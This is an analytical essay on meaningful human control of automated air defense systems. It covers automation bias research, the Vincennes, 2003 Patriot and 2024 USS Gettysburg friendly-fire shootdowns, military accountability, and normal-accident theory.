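Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defense systems that at least 60 countries have used: 11 close-in weapons, 11 longer-range systems such as Patriot, and six defenses against ballistic missiles. They then studied five shootdowns in detail, including Iran Air flight 655 and the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and concluded that human control had become "meaningless" in some situations.

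"Meaning-less Human Control", a 2021 report on air defense systems, describes two ways human control can lose its meaning. An operator's decision can lack significance because the engagement is too fast and too complex to think through. Control can also erode over the years, as each upgrade hands a few more tasks to the computer. Operators end up with little to do most of the time, yet they have the nearly impossible job of spotting the one occasion when the computer is wrong.

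For some of the weapons, the catalogue gives a response time, which is the time from detecting a target to firing at it in automatic mode. It is about six seconds for many of the close-in weapons. Nobody can deliberate much in six seconds, so the argument is convincing for those weapons. But the response time is only the fastest that a weapon can fire, and a crew may have longer to decide. A missile system that could fire at an airliner ten seconds after detecting it doesn't have to fire then, and the crew might have minutes to wait and check.

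The catalogue also relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing. As Bode and Watts acknowledge, the rules of engagement are mostly secret, and a weapon that can fire automatically may rarely do so. Patriot also doesn't quite fit their account of a gradual decline in human control. It had an automatic mode when the Army first fielded it, and the main change was in the Army's willingness to use that mode.

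They argue more convincingly that in semi-automatic mode, approving the computer's choice differs little from failing to veto it when time is short. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement on a track that the system had misidentified. The operator's formal power to refuse did not prevent these engagements.

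According to Bode and Watts, operators have real control only if they understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and can question the system's output. These conditions specify what a crew would need to notice a wrong engagement, which the stoppable test leaves vague.

The 2003 crews fell short on all three. The crew that fired on the Tornado knew little about what else was in the air, the director near Karbala apparently lost track of which mode the batteries were in, and nobody at Echo Battery checked the target's data before the launch.

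Still, in all five cases an air defense shot down the wrong aircraft, so the sample can show how supervision fails but not how often. Bode and Watts do mention the frigate *Sides*, whose captain held fire on flight 655, but Alpha Battery is the better counterexample. Its officers reportedly overruled both the computer and an order to launch, which is a very strong example of meaningful human control. "Meaningless" fairly describes supervision at some consoles, but it is too strong for supervision in general.

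### Watching a machine that is usually right

Hawley explains why crews like Alpha's may be the exception. A Patriot operator can sit for hours while nothing unusual happens, and staying alert is hard and stressful. After a long run of correct results, people stop making checks they would otherwise make. They also lose skill because the computer usually runs the engagements. When something goes wrong, they are slow to notice it and then to work out what is happening.

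Hawley argues that automation often increases the need for training, although armies tend to assume the opposite. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. According to a book that Bode and Watts quote, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the call to fire on the Tornado. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. He is no longer sure what adequate training would be, and he calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

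He held much of this view before the shootdowns. In 1992 he wrote a paper, unpublished at the time, that warned about automation in air defense. He recalls a compliment from a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation, who told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. He admits that researchers are much better at predicting the kinds of error than their number or timing. But a warning written 11 years before the shootdowns is better evidence than an explanation offered afterward.

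Experiments support his claim about watching. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on patrol aircraft were missing submarines. In a test published in 1948, he had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours. They were told to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened twelve times in each half hour. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

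Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias more directly in 1999. They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit and gave half of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

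Kahn and colleagues call these errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. The Patriot crews of 2003 saw a false warning and acted on it, so they more closely resemble the students who obeyed the faulty aid than Mackworth's subjects, who missed signals because they were bored. A more alert crew might therefore have fired just as quickly.

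Experience doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 experiment in which Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. A little knowledge may also be worse than none, at least for errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioral research in which people who knew nothing about a technology tended to fear and reject it, while people with slight familiarity became overconfident in it. A lieutenant just out of a short course would probably be overconfident.

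Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from civilians, and much of it from older kinds of automation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that research on the bias in modern AI-driven workplaces is still limited. There is even less research on soldiers. When 236 West Point cadets took part in a survey experiment in May 2025 on identifying targets with help from an algorithm or a human analyst, there was almost no other behavioral research on automation bias in the military. A survey also does not reproduce the pressure of believing that a missile is coming.

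Newer work suggests that people can rely on a machine and still underuse its predictions. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) showed participants an AI's predictions before they made their own judgments. Participants put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high, as Hawley would expect, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

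In that experiment, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. That makes sense if the AI is more accurate when it is more confident. The policy would not have saved the Tornado, because the jet met the computer's criteria for a missile and nothing seems to have marked the result as doubtful. A Patriot crew facing an apparent missile also lacks the extra few minutes that a fact-checker can spend on a hard case.

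### Decisions made before the engagement

If people are this bad at catching a machine's errors at the last moment, perhaps we should look for control earlier. CNA, a research organization that analyzes US military operations, argues that people exercise control throughout the planning of an operation (CNA 2018). They decide where to put a weapon, what it may shoot at, which routes friendly aircraft will fly, and who shares information with whom. Most of what determines the outcome is settled before anyone approves or vetoes a shot.

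CNA supports this with evidence that people often misjudge whether to fire even without automation. Mistaken identity led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In Kunar Province in 2011, for example, soldiers who expected to be attacked mistook girls cutting grass with sickles on a ridge for four people digging, one of whom seemed to be carrying a weapon. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four.

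From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan tried to reduce the decisions soldiers had to make under pressure. They studied normal civilian life in an area before operating there, and placed snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery and bombs. According to CNA, civilian casualties caused by international forces fell, with no apparent harm to the missions.

The same approach reveals several missed chances to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown. Planners put Patriot batteries in the Karbala Gap but did not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base. A radar plane was tracking both Navy jets and had reported them as friendly, but the Patriot system did not match those reports to its own tracks, and the Army had not trained operators to do so. People under no pressure could have fixed any of these problems days or months earlier.

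Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has accepted a version of this argument. It wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. According to Bode and Watts, it reasoned that these weapons work in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and let a human override them. Bode and Watts reply that limits on where and how a weapon operates can fail, so the person at the point of use still has to be able to judge the target.

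The Afghan evidence does not really contradict them. Soldiers and pilots there still made the final decision, so the results are a reason to add earlier controls while keeping the later one. In one of CNA's cases, from 2010, American helicopter pilots attacked a convoy in Uruzgan that they mistook for enemy fighters. They stopped when they saw brightly colored clothing, which suggested that women were present. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties, and it would probably have caused more without this late check.

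CNA also wants diplomats to focus less on human control and more on reducing mistaken attacks. That is a sensible goal, but the hypothetical sealed gun would meet it without being governable. Earlier decisions amount to control only if the weapon follows them and people can change them when circumstances change.

### A veto that failed and a limit that held

The F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest case of a veto going unused, since people at three sites could have prevented the launch or aborted the missiles and nobody did. According to CNA, the system engaged automatically a few seconds after the operator put the firing units into operation. This supports Hawley's account over the military's suggestion that someone ordered the launch.

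Both views of control explain this case fairly well. The crew understood too little about the mode and the target to use their veto, and better planning could have kept the jet from becoming a target. But the case counts against relying on earlier limits alone. Keeping the launchers on standby was such a limit, and because someone had to lift it during an apparent attack, it depended on the same hurried judgment as a veto.

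After the F/A-18 shootdown, Hawley writes, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, imposed a stricter limit. Batteries could no longer engage anything, even in self-defense, unless Air Force controllers specifically authorized the shot. The order may have taken time to arrive, since Echo Battery reportedly still had authority to fire the next day, but no Patriot launched again during the invasion. The operators' vigilance and training had not suddenly improved, which is a reason to look at decisions made in advance when judging human control.

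The restriction is less impressive as a model for running an air defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and Hawley says the restriction effectively "took Patriot out of the fight". A rule that nearly disables a weapon will almost always keep it within bounds. This one did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The invasion was also nearly over, so a few weeks without another shootdown is weak evidence that the restriction prevented one.

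### When automatic fire is needed

Despite his criticism, Hawley supports highly automated air defenses. He thinks they are clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires so many missiles at once that people cannot keep up.

Rough arithmetic supports him. Bode and Watts's catalogue includes the Russian S-400, which can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. If one person needed ten seconds to check each target, checking all 36 would take six minutes. A ballistic missile fired from 300 kilometers away would land in about four minutes. More operators would help, but they would also need time to divide up the targets and coordinate.

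Hawley therefore worries about operators who trust the machine too little as well as those who trust it too much. In a mass attack, a crew that insists on checking everything may let missiles through. He borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for the situation in which the automation is not reliable enough to leave alone and people are not good enough at supervising it. In 2017 he expected armies to remain in it for the foreseeable future.

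Hawley recommends what he calls prudent use, in which crews learn from experience when they can trust the system and when they should look more closely. In a saturation attack, though, there is no time to look closely, so people have to exercise control by deciding whether to turn on automatic fire, for how long, and what the computer may treat as a missile. Hawley's position on mass attacks is therefore closer to CNA's than his complaints about Patriot suggest.

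Iraq fired too few missiles in 2003 to amount to a mass attack, so the need to react faster than a person can think was almost always hypothetical, while the risk to friendly aircraft was real. Commanders could not have known this in advance, which gave them a reason to keep automatic mode available. It was a weaker reason to leave that mode on, particularly since nobody had settled how a crew would tell an aircraft from a missile when the computer got it wrong.

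That kind of error can also defeat the earlier limits and the crew's veto at once. If the computer labels a jet a missile, a rule that permits automatic fire only at missiles does not protect the jet, and the crew has little time to object.

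## Whether faults were corrected after each accident

In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets because their screens showed the jets as missiles. In December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two friendly jets for missiles and fired on both within about a minute. *Gettysburg* uses Aegis, so repairs to Patriot could not have prevented this. But it is the same class of ship as *Vincennes*, and the Navy had had 36 years to learn from the mistakes of that ship's crew.

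### What the Navy changed after 1988

Fogarty asked for better displays on Aegis ships, and Admiral Crowe backed him. It is hard to establish when ships received them, though no public account of a later Aegis accident lists a missing altitude reading as a cause.

The Navy also studied how crews make decisions. In October 1988, psychologists testified to the House Armed Services Committee about the shootdown and human judgment under stress. The Navy then began a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which ran through the 1990s. Its researchers put officers through simulated air defense problems and built prototype displays for them. One display plotted a track's height over time, so flight 655 would have appeared as a rising line. Another listed the evidence for and against the idea that a track was a threat, which might have shown the *Vincennes* crew how much their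 case for an F-14 depended on one brief signal.

The program also trained teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it and to correct each other's mistakes. The crew of *Vincennes* had needed such training. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody passed the warning on. The research was a serious attempt at repair because it sought to reduce crew errors through design and practice. But a prototype can't prevent accidents until it is installed on ships, and the Navy has to teach teamwork again to each new crew.

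The Navy did much less to hold individuals responsible. General Crist wanted a letter of censure for one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci set it aside. For his time as captain, Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a medal senior officers often get at the end of a command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

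The payment made the government answerable in a limited way. Perhaps Rogers deserved no punishment, as Crowe believed, because he acted reasonably on what he was told. If so, responsibility lay partly with whoever ordered ships to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy and whoever approved the displays. None of them faced public consequences either.

### What the Army knew before 2003

The Army had more warning than the Navy. Hawley says he talked to Patriot's system and training developers several times in 1992 about the risks of automatic mode and "got nowhere". He wrote his paper that year to focus those discussions.

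His paper was one of several warnings. Soldiers returning from the 1991 Gulf War reported near-shootdowns of friendly aircraft and attributed them to classification and identification errors in automatic mode. Later operational tests, in which soldiers use equipment under realistic conditions, produced some of the same kinds of incidents that occurred in 2003.

The tests are the best evidence that the Army could have known, because the errors happened in front of people whose job was to look for them. But Hawley gives no dates or numbers for the tests, and he had an interest in showing that his warning was right. The Defense Science Board independently found that Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises, which supports part of his account.

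The warning in a 1992 paper about automation was too general for the Army to foresee that a Tornado descending toward Kuwait would fit its definition of an anti-radiation missile, but the Army could still have taken precautions. It could have kept its original advice to leave automatic mode off against aircraft, or given crews more practice at questioning the computer. Instead it cut their training. On the correctable test, this is worse than missing a fault, because people had found the problem and reported it.

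### What changed on Patriot

The 2003 shootdowns led to changes. The Air Force took over approval of Patriot shots during the invasion, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. The Army replaced the standby safeguard that had failed near Karbala and added more oversight to engagement decisions. It also included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators how to query the system for evidence that its label for a target was right or wrong. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been that the Army accepted the system could be wrong.

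Moving the authority to fire adds another person who can refuse, but it does not make the computer better at classifying aircraft. That person helps most if they have separate information, such as an Air Force radar track of the same jet. If they see only Patriot's label, they may repeat the crew's mistake.

The Army's board of inquiry had criticized training built on "rote drills", a fault Hawley considers only partly corrected. By 2017, courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Outsiders and researchers had proposed new ways to train crews, but the Army had mostly added material to the old courses.

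Most worryingly, errors like those of 2003 were still occurring in tests of Patriot software upgrades. They were most common when a test departed from its script and the operators faced a situation they had not trained for.

Tests are meant to reveal errors where they kill nobody, but finding errors this way is reassuring only if the Army then fixes them. Similar errors had appeared in tests before 2003, and the Army went to war without fixing them. Hawley's account ends in 2017, so it does not cover whether the Army has done better since.

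The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, but Central Command decided against any discipline. Hawley's objection to the reprimand implies that the blame lies higher up, with the people who set the training and told crews to trust the system. There is no public sign that any of them was held accountable.

### The night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown

*Gettysburg* was in charge of air and missile defense for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts. The group entered the Red Sea in December 2024 to fight the Houthis, who had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The shootdown, in which nobody died, is the best-documented recent case of an Aegis ship firing on friendly aircraft. The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation report in December 2025.

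The cruiser and the carrier had little recent practice together. *Gettysburg* had rejoined the group only three or four days before the shootdown and had operated with it on seven of the previous 45 days, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A member of the group's staff told investigators that he would have liked a joint training voyage "longer than two days", because they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

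On the evening of 21 December, *Truman* launched jets to strike targets in Yemen. *Gettysburg* had not helped plan the mission, although it was responsible for distinguishing the returning jets from enemy missiles. Air Force Times reports that the air defense briefing for that night lacked full approval from the air and missile defense commander and did not reach every unit involved.

The jets took off at about 5 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time. Link 16 was down from about 6 until just after 9. American ships and aircraft use this data network to exchange tracks, and friendly aircraft use it to report their own positions. The Houthis then responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders sent some of the strike jets to help defend the ships. The captain of *Gettysburg*, Justin Hodges, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to express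 concern.

By 11:25 p.m. the jets were coming back to land. Two F/A-18s were still in the air, but people on *Gettysburg* thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets' tracks were labeled "unknown" on the ship.

Each system the crew might have used to correct that label had a problem. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, sometimes displaying old replies and sometimes not displaying replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode that has replaced Mode 4. Link 16 had also been unreliable. The ship had reduced its own radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

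The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty. This mattered because a fault makes an aircraft's silence weaker evidence that it is an enemy. Suppose, with invented figures, that working equipment fails to show 5 percent of friendly aircraft on IFF and 5 percent on Link 16. If the two failures are independent, one friendly aircraft in 400 will be missing from both. If the equipment then deteriorates until each signal is missing half the time, one in four will be missing from both, 100 times as many. A crew that does not know about the fault has no reason to discount the silence and will treat it as strong evidence of an enemy.

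*Gettysburg* fired its first missile at the jet that was about to land. The two airmen aboard saw it go up and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi drone. Then the missile turned toward them, and they ejected just before it destroyed the jet. One had minor injuries.

The second jet had taken fuel from the first shortly before. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile turning toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and told his colleague to wait "one more second" before ejecting. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them after its motor burned out. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

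### Why nobody stopped the second shot

Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." At 11:25, the strike group's military lawyer noticed that a supposed cruise missile was showing as a friendly track. But the group's battle watch captain, who supervised the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, people on *Gettysburg* ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and there was confusion about what the ship was shooting at.

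The five-minute delay endangered the third aircraft more than the second jet, because the cruiser fired its missiles at the first two jets within about a minute. To spare the second jet, someone would have had to recognize the first mistake and get an order through in seconds. Still, Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators concluded the admiral in charge of the strike group should have prevented the second shot.

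There had been better chances to prevent the shootdown earlier. Investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to do so but did not speak up firmly enough. The Navy calls speaking up this way "forceful backup", and its researchers had tried to teach much the same skill after *Vincennes*. In 1988, sailors on *Sides* recognized an airliner, but their view never reached Rogers. In 2024, a lawyer saw a friendly track, but the people who could have stopped the firing did not act on it in time.

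The investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision, and nothing in the published findings suggests that Aegis fired by itself. They judged his decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They also found that he had lost track of the situation, that his team could not help him recover, and that some of the earlier decisions that limited his options were outside his control. They still held him responsible because he could have understood and addressed the faulty equipment and the crew's weaknesses.

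That seems fair, but it leaves open how much he could have learned. Reports of the IFF failures had not gone up the chain of command properly. A captain is responsible for making sure such reports reach him. His superiors are also responsible for checking that a ship can tell friends from enemies before they put it in charge of a group's air defense.

### What the Navy repaired

After the shootdown, the Navy discovered that the IFF problem extended beyond *Gettysburg*. An officer told reporters that the fault was "across the board" in the way IFF worked with other parts of Aegis, and that the Navy and its contractors were fixing the software. The Navy had spent more than $55 million on Aegis faults since the incident and had begun 15 training initiatives.

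This accident led to a wider repair. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and any of them might have had the same fault. But the work was unfinished almost a year later, when the officer said the Navy was still "on a path" to clearing the backlog.

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), omits the equipment and attributes the failure to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion. Someone who read only that summary would think the crew had failed with working equipment, and would have no reason to ask whether other ships had a faulty IFF.

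The Navy had known about much of this before the accident. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment it identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets *Gettysburg* work with other units, including problems with identification and shared tracks. These faults were more serious than the ordinary equipment problems that ships sail with, because they affected the evidence the crew would use to decide whether to shoot.

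The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, was also finding problems in Aegis. Its *Aegis Modernization Program* reports that tracking exercises run by another cruiser, *Chosin*, in March 2025 revealed performance issues in Aegis and in the network through which ships share radar data. On *Gettysburg*, IFF had sometimes failed to match up with that same network. DOT&E also judged one Aegis version "not currently operationally suitable" because it was too unreliable, and repeated its advice from the previous year to fix the displays and radar. The report does not mention IFF or *Gettysburg*, so its findings show only that the Navy had a wider reliability problem.

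By April 2026, the Navy was describing faster repairs. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs the office that buys the Navy's combat systems, said the Navy could now observe how systems performed in combat and send improvements to ships already at sea (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). His main example was defense against drones. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that the IFF system on every ship has been repaired.

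Friendly fire continued in the war with Iran, though the 2026 cases are poor evidence about these repairs. In March, CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defenses for the loss of three American jets in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). TWZ later relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that an American F-16 went down in December after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

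### Who answered for *Gettysburg*

Hodges left *Gettysburg* on 30 January 2025, less than six weeks after the shootdown, after commanding the ship for almost two years. Officials said that he was leaving on schedule, and the Navy uses the word "relieved", which appears in some reports, for any handover of command, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over* (2025), an article on Military.com.

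After the carrier *Truman* hit a merchant ship in February 2025, the Navy announced that it had removed the ship's captain because it had lost confidence in his ability to command. But for the shootdown, the Navy says only that it took "appropriate accountability actions", and it blacked out names and punishments in the published investigation. A senior officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

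Nobody outside the Navy can check whether the punishments were serious or who received them. Some secrecy may help an inquiry, since witnesses might be less frank if the Navy published everything. But Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer *Cole* when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and Congress need to know who was held accountable. Even airmen from the strike group seem to have doubted that anyone would be. Accounts of the shootdown appeared on social media, which investigators linked to the aircrew's anger that nobody was acting to prevent another one.

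One senior officer, fleet commander Vice Admiral George Wikoff, publicly accepted blame. When he approved the investigation, he wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment and lack of proficiency. His admission places some responsibility above the ship, where decisions about training and readiness had been made. It is not publicly known whether the admission had any consequences for him.

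### Comparing the faults

The three cases involve different faults, and the armed forces repaired some much better than others.

| Fault | Known beforehand? | Repair | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altitude on the large screens (1988) | Not publicly | Fogarty and Crowe asked for new displays | None known |
| Doubts did not reach the person deciding (1988) | Not publicly | Research and team training | Yes, on *Gettysburg* |
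| "Ready" released a shot (2003) | Not publicly | A control that requires consent to each engagement | None known |
| Patriot labeled friendly aircraft as missiles (2003) | Yes, from tests | More oversight and some new training | Similar errors in later tests |
| Mode 4 IFF was unreliable (2003) | Yes, from exercises | Mode 5 replaced it | *Gettysburg* did not always display Mode 5 replies |
| Aegis IFF software fault (2024) | Yes, in part | Under way in December 2025 | Too early to know |

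The clearest success is the standby control on Patriot. The fault was specific and could be designed out, and the new control does not depend on a director remembering which mode the batteries are in. The Navy had no equipment change that could ensure a sailor would contradict a captain, so it had to rely on training, and *Gettysburg* and the rest of the strike group had trained together too little.

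IFF problems occurred in all three cases but had different causes, so it is partly misleading to call IFF the worst failure. On *Vincennes* an operator left an instrument pointed at the wrong place. The Tornado's transponder probably lost power, and on *Gettysburg* the ship's own equipment was at fault. Fixing any one of these faults would not have fixed the next. In each case the crew relied on a signal that could fail without their knowledge, and better codes such as Mode 5 did not change that.

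The *Gettysburg* case also shows that a lesson learned in one service may not reach another. The Army had taught Patriot crews since 2003 that a track labeled as a missile might be a friendly jet. The Navy had long studied the *Vincennes* case, but the mistake there was about whose aircraft it was. The *Gettysburg* crew mistook aircraft for missiles, as the Patriot crews had.

### Whether inquiry and repair count as governance

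Armed forces can argue that this record, even with its failures, shows that they govern these weapons. They investigated each accident, criticized their own people, published at least part of the findings, and changed equipment or training. Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second-ranking officer, called the Navy "a learning organization" when it released the *Gettysburg* findings. The officer who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the findings to dozens of units. An outside regulator would not have found the IFF fault more easily than a Navy team with access to the ship, its crew and its data.

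A weapon whose owner hid its accidents would be much harder to govern. A fault that comes back once in 20 years does not prove that the repairs were useless, since they may have prevented other accidents that nobody can count. Requiring that no error ever recur would also be unreasonable, because no large organization could meet that standard.

The quality of the inquiries varied, though. The Pentagon published Fogarty's report within two months, but the public version did not make clear that *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters when it fired. Crowe acknowledged this only in 1992, after journalists reported it. Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary on the F/A-18 shot down in 2003. The *Gettysburg* report took almost a year, and its conclusions about accountability were blacked out. Outsiders can learn roughly what went wrong from these documents, but it is much harder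 to tell whether the faults were fully corrected.

A more serious objection is that the inquiries came after accidents that people had already been warned about. If a known fault becomes urgent only after a jet is lost, the correction comes too late for the people in that jet. Patriot had made similar errors in tests, and *Gettysburg*'s sailors had watched their IFF fail for weeks. In February 2024, in the same sea, a German warship fired on an American drone by mistake, according to Business Insider, and the missiles missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

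The record on the correctable test is mixed. The armed forces are fairly good at repairing a specific fault after an accident exposes it, but much worse at acting on the same information beforehand. The record on the answerable test is worse. No formal punishments are publicly known in the 1988 and 2003 cases, and the Navy will not say who was punished in the 2024 case.

The crew of a ship or battery can act on a fault before it is repaired. When *Gettysburg*'s IFF began to fail, its captain could have required a second source of evidence before firing at an unknown track, or asked the carrier to confirm which jets were still in the air. Either step would have taken time, and a ship that waits too long may be hit, as *Gravely* nearly was in the same sea eleven months earlier. The sailors on watch in *Gettysburg* could not weigh that risk against the risk to their own jets, because nobody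 had told them that the IFF was failing.

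## Whether such accidents can be prevented

If someone had told the sailors on watch that *Gettysburg*'s IFF was failing, they might not have shot down a friendly jet, so in that sense the accident was preventable. But one well-known theory holds that accidents are inevitable in machines of this kind, and that even with the IFF repaired, some other combination of small faults would eventually have done the same harm. If the theory is right, good management can make shootdowns rarer but can never fully govern the weapon.

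Other researchers reply that a good enough organization can run dangerous technology for decades with very few failures. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, puts much of the blame for such accidents on how armed forces buy their software.

### Accidents that nobody foresees

The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory of "normal accidents" around the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Scharre (2016) recounts the accident in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and the relief valve's indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators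 needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and more than two hours to discover the stuck one.

Perrow thought such accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give" between two parts. If a system is complex but slow, people have time to work out what is wrong, and if it is fast but simple, they can rehearse for the failures they expect. When it is both complex and fast, some failures will happen too quickly for people to respond. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he saw them as a property of the system, however rare they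 may be.

Perrow also doubted that an organization could meet the conflicting needs of a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central authority, because a small fault can spread before anyone has discussed it, but complexity requires people on the spot who understand the system and can improvise. For the most dangerous systems, he thought we must accept the risk, shut them down or radically redesign them.

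Air defense seems to fit his description. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, treats the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as normal accidents. Part of his argument is that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft during the invasion. Even a system that misjudged only one encounter in 10,000 would make 100 errors over a million encounters.

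The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to a very simple weapon. The number of sorties is no evidence for Perrow's more distinctive claim, that people cannot foresee the particular failures.

### Organizations that rarely fail

Researchers who study "high-reliability organizations" start from cases such as air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, which have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seems to predict. Their staff train heavily, worry constantly about failure and study their near misses. These organizations also address Perrow's problem about authority by centralizing it or handing it to experienced people on the spot, depending on the situation.

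The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, is an impressive example of accident prevention. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After losing *Thresher* in 1963, it began checking every part that a submarine needs to stay safe, from design through repair, and required someone with authority to resolve any defect before the boat sailed. From then until 2003, the Navy lost one submarine, *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

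Some of the improvement must have come from better submarines. Inspecting a hull is also easier than preparing a crew to recognize an unknown aircraft in battle. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) points out that researchers mostly studied high reliability in settings where safety did not have to compete with fighting.

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a harder test, the political scientist Scott Sagan's study of the safety of American nuclear weapons. Sagan expected high-reliability theory to explain why none had ever gone off by accident, but he found a long series of close calls. In 1979, for example, a training tape left in a warning computer led officers to believe a Soviet attack had begun. Sagan concluded that the history gave "much stronger support" to Perrow.

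A defender of high-reliability theory could answer that people caught each false alarm, as a reliable organization is supposed to. Sagan would reply that the alarms kept occurring. Much the same record can support either side, which makes the theories hard to test by counting disasters.

Sagan's explanation does carry over to air defense, though. A nuclear force must always be ready to fire and must never fire by mistake, and improving one tends to worsen the other. A ship in the Red Sea has a similar problem. Its crew must be ready to destroy a missile a mile away, as *Gravely*'s had to, but must not fire on a jet after mistaking it for a missile, as *Gettysburg*'s did.

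### Faults that date from procurement

Ding objects that both theories start too late, after the weapon is in service. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials and a contractor agree on requirements, the contractor designs and writes the program, and soldiers or sailors try it near the end. If they find a serious problem, it may cost too much to fix.

He argues that this causes accidents in several ways. Designers who rarely meet the users produce confusing controls, and they miss hazards because they do not know how crews will run the equipment. When users find a hazard during testing, no money is left to fix it. Hawley told him that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", but the Army fielded it anyway.

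Ding's clearest example is a Patriot that failed to fire at a Scud in February 1991. The Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's clock became less accurate the longer its computer ran, and after about 100 hours it was off by roughly a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 meters in that time, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place. Engineers knew about the error and had written a correction, but they hadn't rushed to release it because they doubted that anyone would run the computer that long without restarting it.

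Ding says that a better Army culture could not have prevented this. That seems too strong, since a clear order to restart the computer every day would have prevented it. But he is right that the order depended on engineers and soldiers each knowing what the other was doing.

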